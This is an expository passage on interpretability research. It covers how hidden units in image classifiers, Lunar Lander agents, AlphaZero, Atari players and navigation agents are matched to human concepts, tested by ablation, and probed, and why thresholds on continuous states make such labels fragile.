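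They then compared three labelling methods on hidden units from six networks. Average AUCs were 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. MILAN did much worse than the similarity of its labels to human descriptions had suggested. Its low scores may partly reflect a weakness of the test, because its labels include phrases such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which a text-to-image model can hardly draw. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC.

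Oikarinen and colleagues raise a more basic problem with CoSy, which treats every control photograph as lacking the concept even though some contain it. Tests with generated images therefore have missing labels, and researchers have to use measures that tolerate them, such as AUC. But these measures don't penalise a label for being too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets, generated pictures of dogs will activate it strongly, and "dog" will look like an excellent label. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images only for precision, measuring recall on existing images, and combining the two into an F1 score.

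### Three claims behind one label

When researchers call unit 150 an airplane detector, they may mean any of three things:

- The unit tends to be active where there are airplanes.
- The network uses the unit's output to classify photographs.
- The network uses the unit because its activity indicates airplanes.

Matching scores and CoSy provide evidence only of a correlation between a unit and a concept. A unit could match airplanes perfectly even if the later layers did not use its output. If the unit also responded to tarmac, the later layers might use it to recognise airfields, but mainly because of the tarmac.

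Oikarinen and colleagues similarly distinguish input-based explanations, which describe what activates a unit, from output-based explanations, which describe how its activation changes the network's output. They consider both equally important and note that the same unit may need a different description for each.

### Evidence that the network uses a unit

The usual test is ablation, in which researchers fix a unit's output at a constant, normally zero, and measure how the network's performance changes. The ski resort experiment did this, and Bau and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the 20 units most important for ski resorts and removing the other 492 in the layer. Accuracy on ski resorts fell by 3.7 percentage points, to 77.7%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1%. Across scene classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that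 class to 53.0% on average, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers chose the units on training images and measured the effect on separate images, so the result is not just due to picking units that happened to matter in the test.

An earlier study seemed to show the opposite. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units from three image classifiers to test whether units highly selective for one class were more important. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10's small pictures, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm, mostly because of the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

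Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that the two findings are compatible. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, removing a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a specialised unit does.

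For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class. With so many classes, some would probably show a sizeable drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random directions, using the rotation described earlier. They found that removing a direction did less damage to its worst-affected class than removing a unit did.

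Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit with a higher IoU tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most, but a unit's selectivity for a class predicted the drop better. They think this is because units that match a concept contribute to many classes. Consistent with this, Bau and colleagues found that units important to many classes in their network had higher IoUs than units important to one or none.

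Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict which class's accuracy would drop most when a unit was removed. Using the unit's IoU with each concept, a simple model picked the right class for 38.7% of units in networks it had not seen, far better than guessing among 365 classes. However, using the unit's selectivity for each class instead worked almost as well, at 38.1%, so the prediction hardly depends on concept labels.

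Morcos and colleagues had pointed out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as beds, and that their result might not extend to selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, later changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. Discouraging it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by over two percentage points on one dataset, while encouraging it reduced accuracy in every network they tested. This shows that a network can do without selective units, but not whether ordinary networks rely on the selective units they develop. The ablations suggest that many do.

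Ablation has its own weaknesses. The size of the effect depends on the constant that replaces the unit's output. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation hurt performance more than setting them to zero. A unit may also appear unimportant because other units carry the same information, even if the network normally uses that unit. If ablating a unit does hurt performance, this shows that the network depends on the unit's output, but not which property of the input makes that output useful.

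### Units that produce the concept

The link between a unit and a concept is more direct in a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. Its units act before the image exists, so they cannot detect objects in it. Researchers can instead measure whether changing the units adds or removes an object. Bau and colleagues took a generator of church scenes and removed the 20 units that best matched trees. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed the same. Where trees had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in walls and windows.

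They could also add objects. Forcing 20 door units to a high activation produced doors in plausible places, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same change almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. A unit's effect therefore depends on the activations of other units, and these units draw doors only in some contexts.

The matching units are also not always necessary. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, and another generator drew large windows in some kitchens without activating its window unit. *GAN Dissection* (2018) reports that removing the table and chair units from a generator of conference rooms made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them. The paper suggests that the generator treats chairs as an essential part of a conference room. Still, these experiments are better evidence of a causal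 link between units and a concept than a drop in classification accuracy is, because the concept itself changes in the output.

### Evidence that the concept is the reason

In a classifier, researchers can change the concept in the input and check whether the prediction changes as expected. Mu and Andreas did this with the blue swimming hole and the corridor with an igloo, which they call copy-paste examples. They looked for units with a large weight for a class but a formula that seemed irrelevant to that class. In both cases, the prediction changed in the direction implied by the formula and the weight. A label that described only an accidental feature of the probing dataset would be unlikely to predict these changes.

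The result also depends on how the edit is made. Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted objects. If the object was too small, the classifier usually kept its original prediction. When the object was large enough, the igloo edit worked quite reliably, but an edit meant to change the prediction from street to fire escape did not.

The edited images are weaker evidence about the unit itself, because an edit changes many activations at once. Blue water also changed the predictions of other networks, which do not contain the unit that Mu and Andreas examined. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that all the networks learned a bias in the training photographs. If so, the concept affects the predictions, but it may not do so through that unit. They also warn against treating their explanations as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, or treating the lack of an explanation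 as proof that it does not.

Bau and colleagues also changed photographs in ways too small for people to see. One such change led the classifier to label a ski resort as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas in places where there were no such objects. Over 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the new one. This suggests that the classifier's predictions depend on these units even when their activations don't match what is in the image, but it doesn't prove it, because any change that alters the prediction has to alter some of the units that determine it.

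A more conclusive test would combine both kinds of intervention by adding the igloo while holding the unit at its original activation. If the prediction no longer changes, the igloo's effect depends on that unit.

This test would be easy to set up for the lander. A researcher could change both leg contacts from 0 to 1 in a recorded state, note how the Q-values change, and repeat the edit with unit 19 held at its original activation. Choosing a realistic state is harder. In a rollout, the legs never register contact while the lander is high above the ground, so the network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it lands.

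## Why a continuous state space supplies no ready concepts

Apart from its two leg contacts, the lander's state consists of continuous numbers, for which the matching methods have no vocabulary. The argument that these methods do not transfer directly has five premises:

1. Matching a unit to a concept requires a vocabulary of predicates that exists before anyone examines the unit.
2. For photographs, shared language supplies the concepts and annotators mark where they apply.
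3. A vertical velocity of −0.31 belongs to no named class. "Fast descent" becomes a predicate only when someone chooses a threshold.
4. Different thresholds can lead to different best explanations of the same unit.
5. If the search may choose the thresholds itself, good matches become easy to find and count for less.

There are good objections to each premise, and several premises hold only in a weaker form.

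### Concepts that exist before the search

Bau and colleagues choose a broad set of concepts in the first of three steps, before they record any activations. The order matters because a concept made to fit a unit will match it trivially. If someone defined "type-37 states" as the states that activate unit 37, the IoU would be 1, but the match would add no information about the unit.

However, concepts can be named after they are found. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied networks that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. From recorded runs, they picked out the few moments needed to redraw the path of the robot's hand with straight lines, and grouped similar moments into events. For one of the networks, a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in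 text) then gave each event a short description, which was not used in the matching.

A vocabulary needs to be independent of the unit, but its concepts don't need names in advance. Jin and colleagues kept theirs independent by forming the events without using the activations they wanted to explain. They still had to choose how closely the straight lines must follow the path and how similar two moments must be to count as the same event. These thresholds replace a threshold on velocity and are harder to interpret.

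### Names for continuous quantities

Photographs are made of continuous quantities too. The rule behind Broden's colour labels comes from *Learning Color Names for Real-World Applications* (van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues, 2009), which used the eleven basic colour terms of English. Most speakers apply these terms consistently. Earlier research had asked speakers of different languages to point out the best examples of their colour names on a board of 329 chips. The number of basic terms ranged from two in some Aboriginal languages to twelve in Russian.

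Van de Weijer and colleagues downloaded 250 images for each colour name to connect the names with pixel values. Almost a fifth of the images did not contain the named colour. The researchers estimated how often each name goes with each of 4,000 points on a colour grid. The resulting mapping was more accurate on photographs of cars, shoes, dresses and pottery than rules based on people's labels for isolated colour chips.

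Someone still had to decide how to classify borderline colours, though these decisions don't affect other colours. For one comparison, van de Weijer and colleagues reduced a longer list of colour names to the eleven basic ones by counting eleven violets as purple and six olives as green.

The second premise is therefore right about what photographs have, but the problem with the lander's state is that it lacks names people already share, not just that it is continuous. A researcher could try to create such names by showing people short clips of landings and asking which descents are fast. The answers would probably depend on more than velocity, since the same velocity of −0.31 may look slow high above the ground and dangerous just above the pad.

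### Thresholds from physics and engineering

Some thresholds need no human judgement. A velocity of zero separates leftward from rightward motion and falling from rising. Gymnasium ends a run once the lander's horizontal position reaches 1 or −1, so "out of bounds" also has an exact definition. But "out of bounds" is true at most once per rollout, in the final state, while "falling" is true during most of a landing. Neither predicate would help much in interpreting a unit that is active only during the fastest descents.

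Engineering limits are a more promising source of concepts. A real spacecraft has a maximum speed at which its legs can safely touch the ground, so "faster than the touchdown limit" would be a meaningful predicate. But an agent learns from its reward, and in Lunar Lander the reward for slowing down changes gradually with speed. Nothing in this part of the reward would train a unit to become active exactly at that limit. Finding that no unit matched the limit would be useful, but it wouldn't explain what the units do represent.

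A continuous state space has no built-in boundaries between concepts, so someone has to choose them. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025), a version of their lander study with hand-designed concepts, divides horizontal position into six intervals and altitude into seven. It labels a vertical velocity between −0.4 and −0.2 "moderate descent". A velocity of −0.31 therefore counts as moderate, but a boundary at −0.3 would have put it in a faster class. If 10,000 recorded states all have different altitudes, there are over 10²¹ ways to divide them into seven altitude intervals.

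### How a threshold changes the explanation

The following ten lander states are invented for illustration:

| State | Altitude | Vertical velocity | Unit active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | −0.35 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.48 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.44 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | −0.31 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.4 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 |

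Suppose the vocabulary has two concepts, "high" for altitudes above 0.7 and "fast descent" for vertical velocities below some threshold. "High" is true in states 1 to 4. The unit is active in three of these and also in state 5, so the IoU is 3/5 = 0.60. The score for "fast descent" depends on the threshold:

| "Fast descent" means a velocity below | IoU of "fast descent" | IoU of "high" | Best label |
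|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.60 | high |
| −0.3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.60 | fast descent |
| −0.2 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.60 | high |

All three thresholds for "fast descent" are reasonable, but one makes the unit look like a speed detector and the other two make it look like an altitude detector. The threshold for "high" also affects the result. If "high" meant an altitude above 0.5, its IoU would be 0.80, the same as the best score for "fast descent".

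Cutting every variable into many narrow bins of equal width still requires choosing the width, and bins that are too narrow can make a simple unit look inexplicable. Suppose a unit is active exactly when the vertical velocity is between −1 and −0.2, and the recorded states are evenly spread over that range. With bins 0.2 wide, a formula that joins four bins by OR has an IoU of 1. With bins 0.01 wide, the range contains 80 bins. Jiang and colleagues limit formulas to five concepts, so a formula could join at most five of these bins and would have an IoU of at most 5/80, or about 0.06.

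Equal-width bins also depend on the range they divide. Gymnasium's official range for each velocity is −10 to 10, but all the velocity intervals that Jiang and colleagues report lie between −1 and 1. Twenty equal bins over the official range would therefore put most states in only two of them. Bins with equal numbers of states avoid this, but their boundaries depend on which states the agent visited.

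Graded predicates avoid sharp boundaries by letting a concept apply to a degree. "Fast descent" could stay at 0 until the velocity falls to −0.2, then rise linearly to 1 at −0.4, so that −0.31 counts as a fast descent to a degree of 0.55. IoU extends naturally to such values. It adds up the smaller of the unit's value and the concept's value in each state, and divides by the sum of the larger values.

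In the invented example, this gives "fast descent" a score of 0.63. Moving both ends of the slope by 0.05, to −0.25 and −0.45, lowers the score only to 0.61. With a sharp boundary, moving the threshold from −0.3 to −0.35 lowers it from 0.80 to 0.50. Graded predicates are therefore less sensitive to small changes, but they require choosing two numbers instead of one. If both ends move by another 0.05, the score falls to 0.46 and the best label becomes "high" again. Researchers can measure such grades for colours by asking several people to name the same chip, as in some of the data that van de Weijer and colleagues used for comparison, but nobody has comparable data for the lander.

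Sharp boundaries can also imply strange behaviour. Jiang and colleagues describe unit 5 by a formula that excludes horizontal positions from −0.25 to 0 unless the lander is strongly tilted. In one recorded state, they moved the lander from 0.27 to −0.24, and the unit's output fell from 4.00 to −4.48, as the formula predicts. But the formula also implies that the unit would be active again at −0.26, only 0.02 further left. Testing the unit there would show whether its behaviour really changes at the boundary or whether the boundary only reflects the vocabulary used to describe it.

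### Labels from a vision-language model

A simulator can draw every state as a picture, so a vision-language model might be able to replace the annotators. This has worked in some tasks. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses such a model to extract features that people can understand, and trains a smaller model to imitate its output because the large one is too slow to run throughout training. Agents that used these features in decision trees performed as well as agents with convolutional networks, without human annotation.

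Continuous quantities have proved harder to use as concepts. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) trained agents that first predict a set of concepts from an image and then choose an action from those concepts alone. When GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, the agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, but less than 25% in the video games Boxing and Pong and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The paper attributes the failure in the pole task to its continuous concepts and to GPT-4o's lack of knowledge about the task's physical quantities. In Pong, some quantities also require more than one frame to determine.

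Newer models are better at measuring motion. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the size, speed or acceleration of objects in short videos, giving them one known quantity to set the scale. Each answer is scored by the share of ten error tolerances, from 90% down to 5%, that it meets, and these scores are averaged. The best model scored 53.1%, while people scored 55.6%. *SceneRuler* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-4-Carbon on 158 of these questions, and it scored 62.4%. The paper's own method, in which a model describes the scene and a separate program fits physical laws of motion to the video, scored 70.9%.

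It is less clear how much such answers depend on the video. When Li and colleagues removed the video, GPT-5.1's score on a subset of questions fell from 56.1% to 39.0%, while Grok 4.1's fell only from 47.5% to 44.3%. These models could often guess the answer from an object's typical size or speed. Such guessing would help little with the lander, because its velocities are not in standard units.

The simulator already gives the exact velocity, so better measurement would not solve the problem. A model that estimated velocity perfectly from video would recover only the number −0.31. To get a predicate, a researcher has to ask the model whether the lander is descending fast, and the answer depends on a threshold that nobody has written down.

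This could still be useful. A researcher could vary the velocity in otherwise identical clips and record where the answer changes from no to yes. If several models and people switched at about the same velocity, "fast descent" would have some of the shared meaning that colour names have. If the switching point moved with the wording of the question, the threshold would still depend on the researcher's choice, but that would be harder to see.

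### When the search chooses the thresholds

The remaining option is to let the search try every interval. If 10,000 states all have different vertical velocities, the lowest and highest velocity in an interval determine which states it contains. The number of possible intervals is

10,000 × 10,001 / 2 = 50,005,000

Broden has 1,197 concepts. In the invented example, an unrestricted search would find that "altitude between 0.6 and 1.1" matches the unit perfectly, but nobody would have put this interval in a vocabulary beforehand.

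The search for compositional explanations already covers about 12 billion formulas of length 3, so the comparison with Broden is not quite fair. But the same count gives about 2 × 10²⁶ formulas for the lander if each of its six continuous variables has 10,000 different values.

The danger is also smaller than these counts suggest, because most of the intervals are nearly identical. Suppose a unit is active at random in half of 10,000 independent states. The interval that contains every state has an IoU of 0.5, and choosing the endpoints freely typically raises this by only a few ten-thousandths. Choosing the best single interval therefore cannot make a randomly active unit look like a strong match.

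Formulas are more flexible. With no limit on length, a search could put each active state in its own interval, join the intervals with OR, and get an IoU of 1 for any unit. A limit of five concepts prevents this extreme case, but if the states come from only a few landings, a few intervals may still pick out the particular stretches when the unit was active. Choosing the thresholds on some rollouts and computing the score on others would expose most such matches.

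A predicate can match a unit on new rollouts and still not be a concept that people use. Suppose a unit's output rises steadily with downward speed and crosses zero at a velocity of −0.2137. The predicate "velocity below −0.2137" matches the unit perfectly, on old and new states alike, and may be all that a researcher needs to predict it. But every unit that depends steadily on one variable would get the same perfect score, so the score is no evidence that the unit corresponds to such a concept. In Network Dissection, a good match between a unit and the annotators' outlines was surprising because the annotators drew them without knowing anything about the network.

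Continuous states can have concepts, because a researcher can always define predicates for them. The five premises support only the narrower conclusion that the researcher has to justify the thresholds and check how far the explanations depend on them. The problem does not arise for some agents because their environments, such as board games, define concepts. Another option is to learn the thresholds from the agent's value function.

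### Rare activations and missing maps

Even with a good set of predicates, the image method does not work unchanged. At Network Dissection's activation threshold of 0.5%, an interval that covers a quarter of the states can reach an IoU of at most 0.02, below the cut-off of 0.04. Dividing a variable into six intervals with equal numbers of states would raise this limit only to 0.03.

Jiang and colleagues' threshold of zero avoids this limit, and they leave out units that are active in at most 5% of the states. However, this threshold also raises the scores expected by chance. If a unit is active in half of the states, an unrelated interval that covers a quarter of them has an expected IoU of 0.2.

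The lander network also has no activation maps. In a photograph of an airfield, a map shows whether a unit's activation coincides with the airplanes, the tarmac or the sky. In a single lander state, the craft may be low, slow, upright and left of the pad, and only a comparison with other states can show which of these properties activates the unit. The results therefore depend heavily on which states are sampled.

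### States from the agent's own behaviour

A competent agent slows down as it approaches the ground, so low altitude and slow descent mostly occur together in its rollouts. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 states are low, 2,000 have a slow descent, and 1,900 have both. A unit that responds only to altitude would have an IoU of 1 with "low" and 0.90 with "slow descent". If the two concepts coincided completely, any matching score would be the same for both.

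Neuroscientists have had the same problem when looking for brain cells that represent the value of an action, meaning the reward an animal expects from it. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated cells that represented only the probability of choosing an action. The standard test accepts a cell if its activity is significantly correlated with the value of exactly one action. It wrongly identified 38% of the simulated cells as action-value cells, compared with about 9.5% expected by chance. The choice probability was related to both values, but the test often detected only one relationship and treated the other as absent.

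More varied states can separate concepts that occur together in the agent's own behaviour. A researcher could start the simulator with the lander moving fast near the ground, or record states from other controllers, such as the hand-written landing program that comes with Gymnasium. But the states must stay realistic, because an agent that never descends fast near the ground has had little training there.

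The states an agent visits also change during training, because a random policy and a good one reach different parts of the environment. Ye and colleagues therefore collected concept labels in several rounds while the agent improved. In the pole-balancing task, the agent reached 53% of the maximum reward when they collected the labels in a single round, and 100% with the full method. A probing dataset from an early policy could similarly miss the states in which a later policy's units are useful.

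### Dependence between successive states

Successive states are nearly identical, so 10,000 states contain much less information than 10,000 separate photographs. If a landing takes 250 steps, those states come from only 40 landings. Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by recording more states than they needed and keeping each one with a certain probability. Without this step, the reward in one grid world fell from 99% to 78% of the maximum, and the error in the predicted concepts rose from 5% to 20%.

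Dependence can also make unrelated signals appear to match. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated cells whose activity drifted at random and had nothing to do with the task. The standard test classified 42% of them as representing an action's value, the same share as for cells simulated to represent one. When the researchers compared recorded cells with values from an unrelated simulated task, the test gave the same classification to 36% of cells from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not help, because the test assumes independent trials, and adding trials makes it stricter about noise but not about drift.

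To address this, they also compared each cell with values from other sessions, and accepted it only if its match with its own session was unusually strong. This reduced the share of drifting cells accepted to about 10%, the level expected by chance. In earlier recordings from rats, the share of cells classified as representing value fell from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also missed more real cases, finding 29% of the simulated value cells instead of 42%. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, a reply to this criticism, likewise states that a genuine correlation is hard to demonstrate when both signals change slowly.

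Unlike a brain, the lander's network has no memory, so each activation depends only on the current state and cannot drift independently. A false match can still arise if the unit follows one slowly changing variable and the predicate follows another. Swapping predicates between rollouts would be a useful check, but almost every landing starts high and ends low, so a low-altitude predicate from one landing would match an altitude unit fairly well in another. The test would need landings that take different courses, or it might reject units that really do respond to altitude.

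### Concepts that concern the future or a span of time

Some concepts span more than a single moment. A robot's hand may be in almost the same place when grasping an object as when releasing it, so position alone cannot distinguish the two events. Jin and colleagues therefore describe each moment by a short strip of images, the state of the gripper and how far the task has progressed. They find candidate moments from the hand's movement, so they can miss events that don't change its path, such as an object slipping.

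A memoryless network can respond to the past only as far as the current state reflects it. "The main engine has just fired" is therefore a poor concept to match to the lander network's units unless the engine's effect shows in the velocity. Concepts about the future are more plausible, because the network learns to estimate future reward. A unit might respond to states that usually lead to a crash, even though no single variable indicates that a crash is likely.

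A program can label such states by marking the last 50 steps before every crash in the recorded rollouts. But 50 is another chosen threshold, and the labels depend on the agent as well as on the state. The same position and velocity might precede a crash under an early policy and a safe landing under a later one, so the labels would have to come from rollouts of the policy whose units the researcher wants to explain.

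## Reinforcement learning tasks that do supply concepts

A program can find many chess concepts in any position without anyone choosing a threshold. One example is a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to the far end of the board. Chess therefore shows what researchers can learn about an agent when its task already has well-defined human concepts. In other tasks, researchers have obtained concepts from a game's memory, a simulator, users or a language model.

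### Concept probes in chess

AlphaZero is a chess system that learned by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network alone to see which human concepts they could read from its activations.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are graded. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, contains hand-written functions that score a position for properties such as mobility, king safety and threats. They reused these functions and programmed 116 further concepts. They could then label every position from 100,000 recorded human games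 without annotators.

For each concept they trained probes, which are small models that predict the concept from the activations z₁, z₂ and so on of one layer:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns this sum into a probability. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the network. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. McGrath and colleagues tested each probe on 30,000 new positions. For graded concepts, the score is r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, it is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

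A probe might score just as well without the trained network, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the board itself, on a network with random weights, and on random labels. For many concepts, scores were low on the board and on the untrained network. During training, these scores stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly. Within the trained network, scores typically increased over the first ten of its 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

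*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier and longer version of the study, reports that Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all its separate functions, could be predicted with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth block onward. Other concepts were hard to predict from any layer, and a disproportionate number of them concerned pawns. Prediction accuracy for threats peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply, so someone who examined only the last layer, as many studies of image classifiers do, might conclude that the network ignores threats.

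The probe's largest errors included 12 positions where it rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its scoring function doesn't need to account for a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop during an exchange, so its network needs a slightly different concept from Stockfish's, one that accounts for the capture.

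Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, repeated the experiment on boards small enough for modest computing resources. They trained one agent on a 4-by-5 board and another on a 6-by-6 board. No collections of human games exist for such boards, so they generated positions by having versions of the agents from different stages of training play each other, with some random moves. For each of four concepts, they used 250,000 positions where the concept was true and 250,000 where it was false.

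The agent on the smaller board first came to represent having more pieces than the opponent, then a threat to the opponent's queen, and, after about 50 rounds of training, a possible checkmate. It represented being in check only weakly, even though a player in check has few legal moves and the agent had learned to play optimally. So a concept that seems indispensable to people may be hard to find in an agent that plays optimally.

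On the larger board, probes could detect material advantage and a possible checkmate before training. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's size and to connections that pass a layer's input on unchanged. A high probe score after training is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned these two concepts.

### A probe on a layer and a label for a unit

Each block in AlphaZero outputs 256 activation maps, each with 64 values, one per square of the board. Each map is one unit in the sense used so far, but a probe can weight each of the 16,384 values separately, so it may find a concept that no single unit matches.

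Suppose one unit adds up the value of the player's own pieces and another adds up the opponent's:

| Position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 | Player is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28 | 2 | yes |
| B | 20 | 25 | −5 | no |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| D | 35 | 36 | −1 | no |

No activation threshold on either unit separates the positions where the player is ahead from the others, but a probe with weights 1 and −1 on the two units separates them perfectly. Network Dissection would not find a detector for "ahead" in this layer, although the layer contains all the information needed to identify those positions.

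The rotation test shows the same thing more generally. If Q rotates a layer's activations z, a probe whose weights w are rotated the same way gives the same output, because (Qw)·(Qz) = w·z. Without the penalty on weights, a probe would score equally well on the original and rotated layers, even if the rotation destroyed every match between a unit and a concept. The penalty depends on the axes, since a probe on the rotated layer may need many more non-zero weights. McGrath and colleagues found that a small fraction of the activations was enough for accurate predictions, which they interpret as a sign that units specialise. This is indirect evidence for labels on single units, because they did not report how well each unit matches each concept.

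A probe also shares the main weakness of a matching score, in that it shows only a correlation. McGrath and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting another property that accompanies the concept. Intervening on a single concept is difficult because chess concepts depend on each other. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, the position cannot be changed to make the queen safe without affecting whether the king is in check. The same difficulty arises with unrealistic lander states, so having a ready vocabulary of concepts does not remove it.

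Human vocabulary also does not cover everything in a network like AlphaZero's. When McGrath and colleagues broke AlphaZero's activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, without using any concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts in AlphaZero that chess players do not yet have. To check that a candidate concept carried information, the researchers tested whether they could teach it to another AI agent. They then asked four top grandmasters to study example positions and apply the concepts. Few tasks have experts who could take such a demanding test of unnamed concepts.

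### Labels from a game's memory

According to *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, most concept studies of agents concern systems like AlphaZero, which plan ahead in board games. Video games are another source of labels. An Atari 2600 stores the whole state of a game, including where each object is, in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the games' code to work out what individual bytes mean. They identified 308 variables in 22 games, such as the ball's position in Pong and the current room number in Montezuma's Revenge. A program can read these values for every frame, even if the agent sees only the screen.

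Anand and colleagues mainly used the labels to compare ways of training networks without rewards, but they also probed agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each probe had to pick the exact value of a byte out of 256 possibilities. The table gives the average F1 score over all 22 games:

| What the probe used | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the most common value) | 0.11 |
| Activations of an untrained network | 0.38 |
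| Activations of the trained agent | 0.27 |
| Activations of a network trained on the labels themselves | 0.78 |

Training apparently made the variables harder to read. The trained agent's activations scored higher than the untrained network's in only one game, Tennis. In Pong, the agent won by the maximum margin of 21 points, yet its activations scored 0.09, slightly below the untrained network's 0.10. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they need testing on more agents.

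The type of label may explain part of this. A probe that answers 138 when the ball is at height 137 counts as wrong, but to play Pong well, an agent might need to represent only whether the ball is above or below its paddle. Random filters can preserve a lot of detail from the image because they haven't been trained to discard it.

The memory bytes also show that a value can be discrete without being a concept. "Ball at height 137" is an exact predicate, but it is no more meaningful than a vertical velocity of −0.31. "In room 3" is more meaningful because the game's designers made the rooms separate places. So even researchers with complete access to a game's memory have to decide which differences between values matter.

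Object positions could still be useful for labelling units. With a box around the ball in every frame, for example, a researcher could apply Network Dissection almost unchanged to an agent's convolutional units.

People can also look at the screen directly. *Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game. The method breaks a layer's activations down into a few recurring patterns, many of which detect objects in the game. It then estimates how much each pattern contributes to the agent's value function and policy. The researchers used the method to trace the causes of individual failures, including one that happened because an obstacle was briefly hidden from view. They also found cases where the network detected an object that was not there. The method needs no labels, but someone has to recognise what the highlighted parts of the screen have in common.

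### Labels from a simulator

In navigation research, an agent moves through simulated rooms, and the simulator stores the position of every wall and object. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) used this information to interpret single units. They point out that a simulator provides many labels without extra work.

The agents saw camera images and had to either find a named object or reach a given point. Each had a memory layer of 512 units. The simulator supplied concepts such as whether the target was visible, how far away it was, and whether the agent could reach a spot two grid steps ahead.

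Well-trained agents rarely collide or retrace their steps, so Dwivedi and colleagues made every agent follow routes recorded by a person who explored the rooms thoroughly and bumped into things on purpose. These routes gave 28,000 states for training and 20,000 for testing.

To find the units related to a concept, they first trained a set of decision trees to predict the concept from all 512 units. They then calculated how much each unit contributed to the prediction. The calculation adds the units one at a time in some order and records how much the prediction changes when unit i joins. The unit's contribution, known as its Shapley value, is the average change over all possible orders:

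φᵢ = average over orders of [prediction with i and the units before it − prediction with only the units before it]

In the agent that searched for objects, unit 10 contributed most to predicting whether the target was visible. Its activation was negative when the target, a bowl, was about three metres away and positive at about one metre. Unit 402's activation tended to be positive when something blocked the way ahead.

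A unit can have a large Shapley value without matching the concept well. In the agents that had to reach a point, the units that contributed most to predicting the distance from the start had nearly constant activations throughout a run. Such units cannot track distance, so they must have helped the trees only in combination with other units. For yes-or-no concepts such as "target visible", computing IoU or correlation for each unit as well would have been easy.

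Ablation gave better evidence that some of these units matter. Dwivedi and colleagues ablated units by fixing them at their average activation, then ran the agents again. In the object search, ablating ten units related to the target made the agent's paths much less efficient, while ablating 50 random units had no significant effect. Ablating units related to obstacles also made the paths less efficient but slightly increased the agent's success rate, perhaps because it explored more.

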